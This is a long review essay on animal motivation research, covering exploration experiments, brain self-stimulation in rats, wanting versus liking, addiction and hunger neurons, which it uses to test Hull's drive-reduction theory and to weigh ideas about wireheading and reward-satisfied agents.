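Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave monkeys mechanical puzzles to take apart. In 1950 they reported that the monkeys learned to solve the puzzles without food or any other outside reward, and did so repeatedly. Monkeys later learned to distinguish between objects when the only reward was a puzzle to solve. Depriving them of food seemed to interfere with learning the puzzles. Under Hull's equation, hunger should have strengthened puzzle-solving along with every other habit.

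Robert Butler's 1953 experiment is the best known of the group. He shut monkeys one at a time in a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. The blue door was always unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to push the blue door and ignore the yellow one. In another experiment, by Butler and Harlow, most monkeys kept opening the door for many hours without slowing down.

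Montgomery obtained similar results from rats. He built a Y-shaped maze with one arm that led to a large open box full of wooden blocks, and the rats learned to choose that arm. With Segall, he also taught rats to tell black from white for the same reward. Brown objected that the box offered more room as well as more novelty, and rats will work for a chance to run. Chapman and Levy controlled for space in 1957 and still found that novelty was rewarding. The effect disappeared when the rats were hungry.

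Hunger does not always suppress curiosity. In Glickman's review, hungry rats explored more than well-fed ones in some experiments, less in others, and about the same amount in a few. He thought the most promising explanation was that hunger increases exploration in complicated mazes and reduces it in very plain ones. Animals can also be wary of new objects and places. Young chimpanzees keep away from strange objects until they have had a long time to get used to them, and rats are reluctant to leave the home cage for a raised runway.

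In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten daily trials without food, then began leaving food at the end. The rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start, so the first group must have learned the layout during the unrewarded trials. Psychologists call this latent learning. Hull's later incentive term can explain why food suddenly made the rats run well, but not how they had learned the way, because in his theory a habit grows only after a reward. A defender of the theory can say that leaving the maze was itself a small reward. Latent learning concerns how animals acquire knowledge more than what they want, so it bears less directly on quieting than the puzzle and window experiments do.

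### The defence: a drive to explore

A defender of Hull could reply that his list of drives was too short. Perhaps a monkey in a closed box becomes bored or curious, and looking out relieves that feeling. Solving puzzles and looking through windows would then be further cases of drive reduction.

This reply is easy to make, and psychologists made it often. Glickman lists a manipulatory drive from Harlow, a visual exploratory drive from Butler and an exploratory drive from Montgomery. He also cites the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who warned that a separate drive for each reward would leave psychology with a long list of names that explain little. The rewards in the textbook literature include a turn at a pinball machine, which David Premack used to teach young children a response. Even Brown complained that the reasoning was often circular. Psychologists did not know which drive an animal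 had until they saw how it responded to a strange object. If it approached, they credited it with a curiosity drive, and if it backed away, they credited it with fear.

Breaking the circle requires measuring the drive separately from the exploration it is supposed to explain, as experimenters do for hunger when they count the hours since a rat last ate. Butler came close in 1957, when he varied how long monkeys went without anything to look at and found that longer deprivation led them to open the door more often. Glanzer found that holding a rat in one arm of a maze made it more likely to choose the other arm next time. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* (Sackett, Lee and Treat, 1963) reports that rats raised with little sensory stimulation would go to food in a T-maze if it was in a box with a checkerboard pattern, but not if the box was plainer. Normally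 raised rats went to the food in either case. These findings are the defence's strongest support because they suggest that a need for stimulation can build up with deprivation, much as hunger does.

Whether exploring reduces the drive is much less certain. Myers and Miller found that the reward value of exploring could wear off fairly quickly when trials came close together. But in Glickman's review, exploration sometimes declined within a session and recovered fully by the next, sometimes also declined across sessions, sometimes did not decline, and occasionally increased. Montgomery's experiments alone had produced three of these four results. Butler's monkeys, which could look at a busy laboratory, were among the animals that did not tire of exploring.

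Even a clear decline in exploration would be ambiguous. A rat that stops sniffing a block of wood may have satisfied its curiosity, or the block may have become uninteresting. If the rat's curiosity is satisfied, it should lose interest in novelty generally, as a full rat loses interest in most food. If only the block has become uninteresting, the rat should turn to something else that is new. After seeing one arm, the rats in the cross-shaped maze went to the other, so their interest had moved to the new arm with no sign that it had shrunk.

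Harlow had suggested that the sights outside the box aroused the monkey's drive to explore. Brown also objected that the monkey could not see them until it had opened the door, so something else must have motivated it to start pushing. Brown offered several candidates: being unable to see, the noises of other monkeys, anxiety at confinement, or an expectation of seeing something. If the motive was anxiety, the view relieved it, and Hull's theory still holds. In support of this, Brown noted that monkeys would not learn to open a door that revealed a large dog. If the motive was expectation, the view was an incentive that drew the monkey toward it.

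The monkey's avoidance of the dog is weak evidence for the anxiety explanation, because nearly any theory would predict that a monkey avoids a frightening sight. Glickman retells an observation by Charles Darwin that counts against the anxiety explanation. Darwin put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag and left it in a compartment of the monkey house at the London zoo. The monkeys were afraid of snakes, yet one after another they came up to the bag and peeped in. Although this was not a controlled experiment, an animal that wanted only to feel less anxious would have left the bag alone.

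The psychologist Daniel Berlyne developed the most careful version of the defence. Psych Web's *Competence Motivation* quotes his 1954 definition of curiosity as a drive "aroused by novel stimuli and reduced by continued exposure". On this account, a rat that sees a strange object becomes curious, examines it until the curiosity subsides, and learns whatever response led to this relief. This explains why exploration wanes as things become familiar. Unlike Hull's general drive, however, Berlyne's curiosity specifically promotes exploration.

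Berlyne's account of curiosity also leaves a puzzle about why animals look for novelty. If new things arouse an uncomfortable drive, the simplest way to avoid the discomfort is to stay among familiar things. Montgomery's rats instead learned to choose the arm of the maze that led to the blocks. On Berlyne's account, they were seeking out the cause of their curiosity so that they could then get rid of it, but an animal seeking relief has no reason to arouse the drive in the first place.

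One can avoid this problem by supposing that monotony causes the discomfort. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that animals seek an optimal level of arousal, so that an overstimulated animal looks for calm and an understimulated one looks for excitement. This fits the behaviour of the monkeys in the box and of animals that retreat from something too strange. The proposal is difficult to test unless one knows in advance an animal's optimal level and how far the animal is from it. It also contradicts Miller's claim that reward is always a fall in stimulation, because a bored animal finds an increase rewarding.

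Berlyne kept drive reduction but became less confident in it. In his summary of *Conflict, arousal, and curiosity* (1960), he said he was somewhat surprised that the book ended with "a highly modified form of drive-reduction theory", because the original theory seemed to have more and more shortcomings, even in explaining the facts it was meant to explain.

The defence would weaken the argument about quieting almost as much as it helped it. Suppose that animals have a boredom drive and that exploring relieves it. An animal that had dealt with its hunger, thirst and fear would then become bored, and lying still would make the boredom worse. It would be seeking relief, as Hull said, but could get it only by finding something to do. The idle agent of the Lebowski theorem needs all its drives to stay low when nothing happens, so it could not have a boredom drive.

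### White's alternative: competence

Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in a 1959 paper that it was a mistake to treat exploration as another drive. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* presents the paper as a challenge to psychoanalysis and its focus on sex and aggression, but Psych Web treats it equally as a break with Hull. White proposed that animals and people have a basic motive to affect their surroundings and become good at doing so. He called the ability competence and the motive effectance. A child who stacks blocks and knocks them down is learning what it can make happen, and in White's view that is reason enough to do it.

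According to Psych Web, effectance differs from a Hullian drive in that it does not come from deprivation, it improves the animal's abilities instead of correcting a bodily deficit, and it is never really satisfied. A child who has mastered one game, for example, goes on to a harder one.

White had a predecessor in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the "pleasure of being a cause". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) credit him with anticipating the idea that drives often interrupt an animal's spontaneous activity rather than produce it. On this account, a rat is active by default, stops to eat when it gets hungry, and then returns to what it was doing. Hull would have expected the rat to become less active as its drives fell.

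The evidence gives White some support. Harlow's monkeys were better at puzzles when they were not hungry, and Chapman and Levy's rats worked for novelty only when they were well fed, as expected if hunger is an interruption. The experiments in which hungry rats explored more are harder to reconcile with his view. Brown's objection to curiosity also applies to White's motive, effectance, because it cannot be measured apart from the activity it is supposed to explain. A motive that is never satisfied is even harder to test, because an experimenter cannot satisfy it and see what changes.

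Later psychologists kept the core of White's idea but called it intrinsic motivation. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) explains that the term covers what an animal or person does out of interest or enjoyment, when the reward seems to lie in the activity. If much of what animals do is intrinsically motivated, removing their needs gives them more time for it. Harlow's monkeys were well fed and safe in their cages, under as little pressure as an experimenter can arrange, and they spent their time taking puzzles apart.

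## Electrical self-stimulation of the brain

When a monkey opens a window, its reward is the view, and a defender of Hull can always suggest that the view relieved some unmeasured drive. In the 1950s, experimenters found that they could reward an animal by passing a weak electric current into its brain, with no view, food or mate involved. They could then test what else the current did, including whether it made the animal more or less hungry.

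### A misplaced electrode

The American psychologist James Olds made the discovery at McGill University in Montreal, where he had gone in 1953 to work with Donald Hebb. In a later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalled that he had misread the title of a talk by Neal Miller and briefly thought Miller was using current to the brain as a reward. Miller was in fact using current that animals disliked and that made them fear the places where they had received it.

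Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught Olds to implant electrodes in rats. They were aiming for a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking. But Olds was new to the technique, and *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) explains that his first electrode ended up much too far forward. Olds let the rat wander around an open area on a long wire. He briefly switched on the current whenever the rat entered one corner, and it kept coming back to that corner.

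*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes Olds's account of what followed. At first Olds assumed the current made the rat curious. The next day he found he could lead it to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a little current for every step in the right direction. On a T-shaped platform, it learned to turn right for current, and later to turn left when he moved the current to that side. Olds then kept food from the rat for 24 hours and put mash at both ends of the T, with current available halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the food.

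This rat died before anyone could examine its brain. Among other rats, some came back for more current and some avoided it. Olds and Milner needed to test many places in the brain, which required a quick measure of reward.

### Counting presses

Milner built a small box with a lever, like those B. F. Skinner had designed, so the rat could deliver the current to itself. Olds and Milner (1954) published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. "Positive reinforcement" means that the animal works to get something rather than to escape something, so the title already challenged Hull.

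Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes measuring reward by how often a rat pressed a pedal that sent current to its brain. Each press gave the rat at most half a second of current, and to get more it had to let go and press again. Rats also pressed by accident when they looked out of the box's only opening. Without current, this happened about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. A rat that found the current rewarding pressed at least 200 times an hour, and one that disliked it pressed two or three times in the whole experiment.

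In one early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes across the midbrain and forebrain, trying to sample sites at random. Rats worked for current at 36 of the sites and avoided it at 11, and it made no clear difference at the other 29. The rate of pressing also varied greatly from site to site. Many of the best sites were in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control eating, drinking and body temperature.

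| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

Olds concluded that the brain cannot work mainly to lower its own excitation, since rats will work to excite so much of it. That would refute Miller's claim that every reward is a fall in stimulation, but only if current in the brain counts as stimulation in Miller's sense, which it may not. Some nerve cells inhibit others, so a current could excite a few cells and thereby calm many more, and pressing rates alone cannot show whether it does. In the Caltech article, Olds expected drive-reduction theorists to make this argument and called it "not totally unreasonable".

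### Excitement, an itch, or a reward

Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the current was a reward and suggested that it merely excited the rat. An agitated animal in a small box with a large pedal would keep hitting the pedal whatever it was trying to do. Others suggested that each burst of current left something like an itch, which the next burst briefly relieved. This would make the result consistent with Hull's theory, because the rat would be pressing to reduce a drive that its last press had caused.

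Olds tested both ideas in a maze with a pedal at the end. Eight rats ran for electrical stimulation and seven for food, all after 24 hours without eating. The rats running for stimulation made fewer errors with practice, which agitated rats would not be expected to do. They learned almost as fast as the rats running for food and ended up running just as fast.

The first run of each day tested whether the rats were running to relieve an itch left by earlier current. They had received no current since the day before, so any itch should have worn off overnight. Yet they reached the pedal sooner each day, taking over 100 seconds on average on the first day and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three.

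The current does have an aftereffect, but not one like an itch. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* describes a rat that gets some free current in the start box of a runway, with a lever for more at the far end. The rat scrambles at the barrier and races to the lever once the barrier is removed. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat stops running within a few trials, even though it still gets the free current. It sniffs around, lies down and yawns. An itch or general excitement would have kept bothering it. Shizgal proposes that a recent burst of current strengthens the rat's expectation of more, so it has no such effect on a rat that expects nothing.

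Shizgal reports that with a carefully chosen site and current, rats will press one lever to start a long burst of stimulation and ignore a second lever that would end it. If the experimenter cuts the burst short, they rush back to start it again. This counts against another possible defense of Hull, that the reward is the relief a rat feels when each burst stops. Such relief does occur at some sites in the brain, where rats turn the current on and then hurry to turn it off.

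### Foot shocks, food and water

To measure how strongly rats were motivated to get the current, Olds used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid in between. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross the grid to get three more bursts at the other. Olds increased the foot shock until the rat refused to cross.

His two accounts of the result differ. In 1958 he wrote that well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for current than hungry rats did for food, and that in some cases the drive for self-stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as a 24-hour hunger drive. In the Caltech article, he wrote that rats took four times as much shock for current as hungry rats would for food. Both could be right, because the first figure is an estimate of drive and the second is a comparison of shocks.

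Other rats could press a pedal for food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed. When a second pedal offered current during those 45 minutes, they almost stopped eating. According to Olds, they would have starved if the experimenter had not intervened. Shizgal cites similar findings from Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965) and from later work by Frank and Stutz.

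However, rats do not always prefer current to other rewards. Conover and Shizgal let rats choose between current and sugar water. When the current was fairly weak, the rats took the sugar water, even though they had worked hard for the same current when there was no sugar water. They chose the current every time only when it was strong. In two other experiments, thirsty rats chose current over water if they had just received some free current, and water otherwise.

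The number of presses required also matters. Olds reports that rats would press one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to another that delivered current. But when each burst of current requires more presses, rats generally take far fewer bursts. When food requires more presses, rats that have to earn all their food in the box press more to keep up their intake. By this measure, they treat food as a necessity and current as a luxury, so it is striking that strong current that took few presses could lead them to starve.

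Conover, Shizgal and a colleague also found a reason current can displace food. When they depleted rats of salt, salt water became much more attractive but current did not. When they let a large amount of sugar water build up in the gut, sugar water lost much of its appeal, while current lost little or none. Shizgal concludes that the current enters the brain's reward circuits beyond the point where signals from the body adjust the value of food and drink. The fullness that ends a meal may therefore do little to stop self-stimulation.

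### Reward that made rats hungry

If reward is a fall in drive, as Hull's theory holds, a rewarding current should make a hungry rat stop eating. A current that makes a full rat eat should be unpleasant, and rats should avoid it.

Experimenters already knew that two areas of the hypothalamus affect feeding. Current in the "feeding centre" makes a rat eat voraciously, and current in the "satiety centre", nearer the middle of the brain, makes it stop. Miller and his colleagues had shown that current in the feeding centre does more than trigger a chewing reflex, because it also makes a rat work to get food when there is none in front of it. According to Hull's theory, rats should want current in the satiety centre and avoid it in the feeding centre.

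Olds gave rats with unlimited food short bursts of free current for an hour a day and measured how much they ate. He then let the same rats stimulate themselves with the same current. They usually pressed at extremely high rates for current that increased eating and much more slowly for current that seemed to reduce hunger, which is the reverse of what drive-reduction theory predicts. At one site in the forebrain, current increased eating by almost 50 per cent, and the rat pressed for it more than 1,000 times an hour. Olds later found that rats actively avoided current in the satiety centre.

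*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. Berridge describes a similar link beyond hunger, in which current delivered freely through rewarding electrodes made rats suddenly start drinking, mating or caring for young. He considers this perhaps the most compelling evidence that turned psychologists away from drive theories.

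These results also weaken the reply that the current rewards a rat by calming its brain. If it did, the rat should have become less hungry. Instead, the current was rewarding and raised drive, which is the observation that would most damage Miller's version of the theory.

In 1958, Olds mentioned two remaining ways to reconcile the findings with drive reduction. The current might have reduced some other drive that had been keeping the rat from eating. Without a separate measure of that drive, this explanation has the same weakness as the curiosity drive that psychologists invented to explain exploration. The other possibility was that cells for hunger and cells for reward lie side by side, and a crude electrode excites both.

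Later experiments lend the second idea some support. Thompson reports that in 1971 Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found some sites where current produced only eating and others where it produced only self-stimulation. In *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*, Gigante, Benaliouad and colleagues (2016) used a virus to make cells in chosen parts of the hypothalamus respond to light, so they could stimulate those cells more selectively. Of 41 rats treated in the area that includes the feeding centre, 21 both ate and worked for the light, 9 only ate, 1 only worked for the light and 10 did neither. *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus* reports that, among about 25 rats, the extra food a rat ate under stimulation did not reliably predict how much it stimulated itself. Gigante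 and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the two behaviours use shared or separate circuits.

If hunger and reward depend on separate circuits, the result is less paradoxical, since hunger would be a side effect of the current and not part of what makes it rewarding. But this would do little to support Hull's drive-reduction theory, because a rat that repeatedly chooses a current that leaves it hungrier is still not choosing based on how much its hunger falls.

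Bodily need did affect self-stimulation at some sites, as Hull would have expected. In parts of the hypothalamus and forebrain, hungry rats pressed faster than full ones. At other sites, male hormones had this effect. One castrated rat pressed readily for a weak current after an injection of testosterone, but ignored a current more than three times as strong once the hormone had worn off. Hull could explain these results by saying that more drive strengthens the habit of pressing, but they fit equally well with the idea that hunger or sexual arousal makes certain rewards more attractive. That idea also accounts for the well-fed rats that pressed thousands of times an hour.

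### Rats that had enough

Rats with access to the current for an hour a day usually pressed at a steady rate throughout the hour, and did so for months. When Olds kept the current available for a day or two, the rats' pressing depended greatly on the position of the electrode.

Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed considerably. One with its electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds thought these rats had reached "some genuine satiation".

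This is the best evidence from self-stimulation that an animal with direct access to reward may settle down. It shows that a rat can get enough of one source of reward, just as it can get enough food. But we can't tell from press counts whether the rat became quiet in general, because they don't show whether it then rested or found something else to do.

Some evidence also suggests that rats do not always seek the strongest current available. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same burst, but one made the next burst slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. Two rats tested for four and six hours switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. They may have preferred that level, or stronger current may have become unpleasant because it spread to neighbouring cells.

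### Captured by reward, but still active

Self-stimulation supports the worry about wireheading. Once rats had an easy and powerful way to reward themselves, they chose it over food, and some would have starved. Wants may have evolved to keep animals alive, but they did not protect these rats from a source of reward their ancestors had never met.

These experiments are limited evidence about whether clever agents would seek out shortcuts. The experimenters installed the electrodes and put the pedal where the rats were bound to step on it. The rats kept using the shortcut once they had experienced it, but they did not look for one or work out in advance that it would be easier than finding food.

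The evidence gives much less support to the other half of the Lebowski theorem, that an agent will leave the world alone once it has its reward. Rats have crossed electrified grids and run uphill over hurdles to get brain stimulation.

Rats also become active when they get the current for free. Free current is a better test of the theorem than current they had to press for, because each press delivered only half a second of it, so a rat that lay down got nothing. In Olds's feeding experiments, the rats had nothing to do to get the current, and they ate. In Shizgal's runway, a rat that had been quietly grooming looked up when the free current began, and started to sniff and explore.

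The rats became quiet when the current stopped. When Olds and Milner switched it off after half an hour, the first rat they tested in the lever box pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds also describes rats so drunk that they lay limp and did not react to unpleasant stimulation. A few bursts of rewarding current got them up, and they then stimulated themselves until the current stopped and they sank back into a stupor.

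Rats often took control of a source of reward without becoming inactive, so the two are distinct. But the free bursts of current in these experiments were brief, and a rat may have stayed active after one because it expected that it could get another. A more faithful test of the theorem would give a rat a steady current that it had learned would never stop.

### Patients with electrodes

Doctors have also implanted electrodes in people's brains to treat conditions such as psychosis, severe pain and Parkinson's disease. In the Caltech article, Olds wrote that patients had stimulated themselves and that their reports were often confused but repeatedly positive. Shizgal notes that some patients described the effect as pleasurable.

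Other reports concern urges more than pleasure. Berridge mentions psychiatric patients who pressed a button to stimulate themselves and felt sudden urges to have sex or to drink. When doctors first switched on one woman's electrode, she talked without stopping, and with further stimulation she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss them. A man who received stimulation in Cologne said he had never visited the city's cathedral and planned to go, and he went the next day. Berridge suspects that such electrodes produce little pleasure and mostly activate dopamine-related brain systems that make things attractive.

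Shizgal agrees that we cannot infer pleasure from an animal's working for something. He cites an experiment in which heroin users worked for low doses of morphine, although they rated these doses zero for both liking and monetary value. They rated salt water similarly but did not work for it. At higher doses of morphine, their ratings matched their behaviour.

Doctors now stimulate a related bundle of nerve fibres with electrodes to treat depression that has not responded to other treatment. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*) report that several teams have seen rapid and lasting improvement in many patients, although longer randomised trials have not yet shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation. Depressed people often enjoy sweet tastes as much as other people do but are less willing to work for a reward. Pallikaras and Shizgal regard a rat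 that works relentlessly for current as the opposite of such a patient.

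## Neural evidence on wanting, liking and hunger

The heroin users and depressed patients suggest that pleasure and pursuit can occur separately. From the late 1980s, experiments on rats deliberately separated the two and led to the theory of incentive salience, which came to explain much of what drive theory had been used to explain. More recently, experimenters have learned to switch the brain's hunger and thirst cells on and off, and some of their findings seem to fit Hull's theory quite well.

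### Rats that liked sugar and starved

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain, produced pleasure. Roy Wise had pointed out that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming, and concluded that the food no longer gave them any pleasure. Berridge says he mostly believed this until he and his colleagues measured pleasure in another way.

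Researchers watched the rats' faces for reactions to taste. Sugar water makes a rat lick its lips and move its tongue rhythmically, as a human baby does, while a bitter taste makes it gape and shake its head. Berridge calls the first reaction "liking", in quotation marks because it may occur with or without a conscious feeling.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to remove up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two regions of the rat forebrain, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. The rats still had normal facial reactions to sugar and to bitter quinine. They could learn to dislike a taste, and the drug diazepam increased their "liking" as it does in healthy rats. Their reactions therefore still reflected how good a taste was and were not just a leftover reflex. Rats with damage this severe can still walk, chew and swallow, but they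 starve to death beside their food unless someone feeds them.

"Wanting" can also increase without "liking". When Berridge and his colleagues stimulated dopamine-related systems with an electrode, rats ate eagerly but showed no more "liking". Experimenters have to inject other substances, such as opioids, into a few small "hotspots" to increase "liking". Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and the right injection can double or triple the rat's "liking" reactions, which dopamine never does. In people, dopamine-blocking drugs reduce the reported desire for more food, cocaine or heroin but don't change ratings of how pleasurable they are.

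Berridge and Robinson proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, a pull that makes an animal notice, approach and work for them. They call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from deliberate wanting, which rests on memories and on expectations about what an action will achieve. Their account competes with others, including one in which dopamine signals errors in predicting reward.

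The starving rats do not by themselves refute Hull's theory. They badly needed food and did nothing to get it, but a defender of Hull could say that the toxin had cut the connection through which drive produces action. To tell whether need pushes animals to act or reward pulls them, we have to look at when they make the effort.

### Effort that comes in bursts

If dopamine worked like a drive, more of it should make an animal work harder for as long as the increase lasts. Berridge describes an experiment that tested something close to this. Rats first learned to work for a reward and to recognize a sound that meant the reward was coming. In the test, working no longer produced anything, but the rats briefly worked a little harder each time the experimenters played the sound.

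The experimenters then injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which kept dopamine there high for about an hour. The bursts of effort during the sound became much larger. Between sounds, the rats worked no harder than they had without the drug, and a sound with no link to the reward had no special effect. Each burst faded within about a minute of the sound ending, though dopamine remained high.

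The amphetamine raised the rats' response to a reward cue, whereas an inner push would have raised effort across the whole hour. When nothing reminded a rat of reward, abundant dopamine made it no more driven than usual. People may need less of a reminder, because vividly imagining a reward can act as a cue.

### The salt lever

In the most surprising of these experiments, a metal lever slid out of the wall, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the ocean into the rat's mouth. The rats found the water disgusting and soon shrank from the lever whenever it appeared.

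Overnight, the experimenters gave the rats drugs that made their bodies lose sodium rapidly. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so these rats had never lacked it. The next time the lever appeared, they jumped on it, nibbled it and licked it as if it signalled sugar. They had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now taste good or bring relief.

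Hull's equation has trouble explaining this, because the rats had learned to retreat from the lever and a new need should have made them retreat faster. Hull could argue that the unfamiliar sensations of salt hunger weakened the old habit, but the rats would still have had no habit of approaching it.

Berridge explains the result with a rule that he credits to two psychologists. Dalbir Bindra, who had complained about the growing list of drives, proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's own power to attract. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that the animal's bodily state changes this power, just as hunger makes food taste better and cold makes warmth more pleasant. The Bindra-Toates rule is roughly

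pull of a cue = bodily need × value of the reward it signals

Suppose the smell of bread has a value of 4, hunger multiplies it by 2, and a full stomach multiplies it by a quarter. The smell's pull on the animal is then 8 before a meal and 1 after it. With no bread and no reminder of it, the value is zero, so the pull is zero no matter how hungry the animal is.

The salt experiment shows that multiplication is only a first approximation. A positive multiplier cannot turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one, so a lack of sodium must change whether salt counts as good or bad, as well as how much it matters.

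Hull's later equation also multiplied drive by incentive, so his theory is closer to the Bindra-Toates rule than it first appears. But Hull held that any need energises every habit and that reducing that need is the reward, whereas under the Bindra-Toates rule a need makes particular things more attractive, and those things are the reward.

| Situation | Hull's theory | Bindra-Toates rule | Result |
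|---|---|---|---|
| A salt-starved rat meets a lever it has learned to avoid | It retreats | It can approach at once | It approached at once |
| A rat returns to a place where it was often hungry but never ate | Learned hunger makes it eat more | It eats no more than usual | It usually ate no more |
| Food goes straight into a hungry rat's stomach | Strong reward | Weak reward, without a taste to attract the rat | Mostly weak reward |
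| A current in the brain makes a full rat eat | The rat avoids the current | The rat may seek the current | Rats worked for the current |

The rule does better than Hull's theory in every row, but it makes weaker predictions. It allows that a rat may seek a current that makes it hungry, whereas Hull's theory rules this out. It also doesn't predict how much a given need will multiply the effect of a given cue.

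The rule seems to apply to people as well. Berridge cites an experiment in which volunteers saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones, although their reported mood did not change. The faces had no effect on volunteers who were not thirsty. People who run short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving anything in particular, but they may want to eat salt by the handful when they come across it.

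### Addiction as a want that grows

Addiction looks like a human case of quieting, in which someone who could repair an unhappy life instead takes a drug that makes it feel bearable. In a 1901 letter, William James joked that happiness is merely freedom from unpleasant sensations, adding, "This is why anesthetics make us so happy". Theories that explain addiction by withdrawal are serious versions of a similar claim.

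According to the opponent-process theory, a drug's pleasant effect sets off an unpleasant reaction, and people come to take the drug mainly to escape the misery of withdrawal. This is drive reduction, with withdrawal as the drive. Long-term users have fewer of one type of dopamine receptor, and proponents of newer versions of the theory argue that these users therefore get less pleasure from ordinary life and need the drug to feel normal. In the 1990s George Koob and colleagues described addicts as trying to restore a "hedonic homeostasis", a phrase Berridge and Robinson quote while disputing the idea.

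Berridge and Robinson's theory began with Robinson's finding that repeated binges on addictive drugs can leave dopamine systems over-reactive to the drug and its cues, a change called sensitisation. Tolerance and withdrawal often mask sensitisation while a person is taking the drug. After the person stops, withdrawal fades, but sensitisation grows for weeks and can last for years. The sight of a syringe or a familiar street corner may then set off an intense urge in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much. The theory therefore describes addiction as a growth in "wanting" without a matching growth in "liking".

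People with Parkinson's disease lack dopamine, and some newer medicines for it stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of the patients who take these medicines develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. The patients do not seem to get unusual pleasure from these activities, and before treatment they had been among the people least likely to become addicts. Withdrawal does not explain these compulsions well, because they begin after patients start the medicine and usually weaken when doctors reduce or stop it.

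Berridge has three objections to the withdrawal theories. First, the loss of receptors probably results from taking drugs, so it cannot explain why people start. Second, dopamine does not cause pleasure, so having fewer receptors for it need not make life less pleasant. Third, addiction persists long after withdrawal has ended. Berridge is criticising the main rival to a theory he helped to invent, but this persistence is hard to reconcile with any theory in which withdrawal means the sickness of the first days or weeks. The receptor version could explain it if the receptors took long enough to recover, but that version would still require a link between dopamine and pleasure, and the rats with almost no dopamine showed no such link.

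People in withdrawal have an obvious reason to take a drug for relief, and relief and incentive can both motivate the same person. But relief does not explain why someone relapses after a year free of withdrawal. The incentive account does, because it holds that a cue can make a comparatively calm person want the drug and go looking for it.

### Cells that signal hunger

Hull could only infer drive from the number of hours since a rat had eaten. Neuroscientists can now measure and control something that resembles it. AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus named after a substance they release, become more active as an animal runs short of energy. Hungry mice eat less when experimenters silence these neurons, and full mice start eating within minutes when experimenters activate them with light, using the same kind of genetic technique as in the feeding-centre experiments.

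*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) tested whether mice find AgRP neuron activity unpleasant. The experimenters let well-fed mice eat two flavours of calorie-free gel and activated the neurons only while the mice ate one of the flavours. The mice later preferred that flavour less. The neurons do not seem to cause anything like nausea, because when the experimenters activated them after the mice had tasted saccharin, the mice developed no aversion to it.

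Hungry mice also came to prefer a flavour they had eaten while the experimenters silenced their AgRP neurons. They spent more time in a chamber where the silencing had taken place, even though it had never contained food. Well-fed mice did not develop this preference, as one would expect if the silencing had rewarded the hungry mice by relieving hunger. The chamber result clearly supports Hull's theory, because relief changed the mice's choices without any taste or meal.

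Another of these experiments gave mice food without relief. Well-fed mice could press a lever for pellets, each of which required more presses than the last, while light kept their AgRP neurons active. Eating could not turn the cells off, and the light stayed on for 80 minutes after the food and levers were removed. In the first session, these mice pressed about as much as truly hungry mice. Over 15 sessions, their pressing fell almost to the level of mice without the light, while the hungry mice, who did get relief from eating, kept pressing. When food was free, however, mice with active AgRP neurons kept eating as much as before. Relief seems to help keep mice willing to work for food, even if they do not need it to keep eating.

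In the most direct test of quieting, Betley and colleagues gave well-fed mice a lever or a hole to poke that turned off the artificial hunger, and gave hungry mice a way to silence their own AgRP neurons. The mice learned which flavours and places went with less hunger, but neither group learned an action whose only result was to make hunger go away. Betley and colleagues conclude that the signal is unpleasant but much milder than, for example, an electric shock.

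### Hunger that falls before the meal

AgRP neurons also behave unexpectedly for a drive. In a hungry mouse, they fall quiet within seconds of the sight or smell of food, often before the first bite. If these neurons push the mouse to eat, the push ends just as the meal begins. If the mouse wanted only to quiet them, it could look at the food without eating it.

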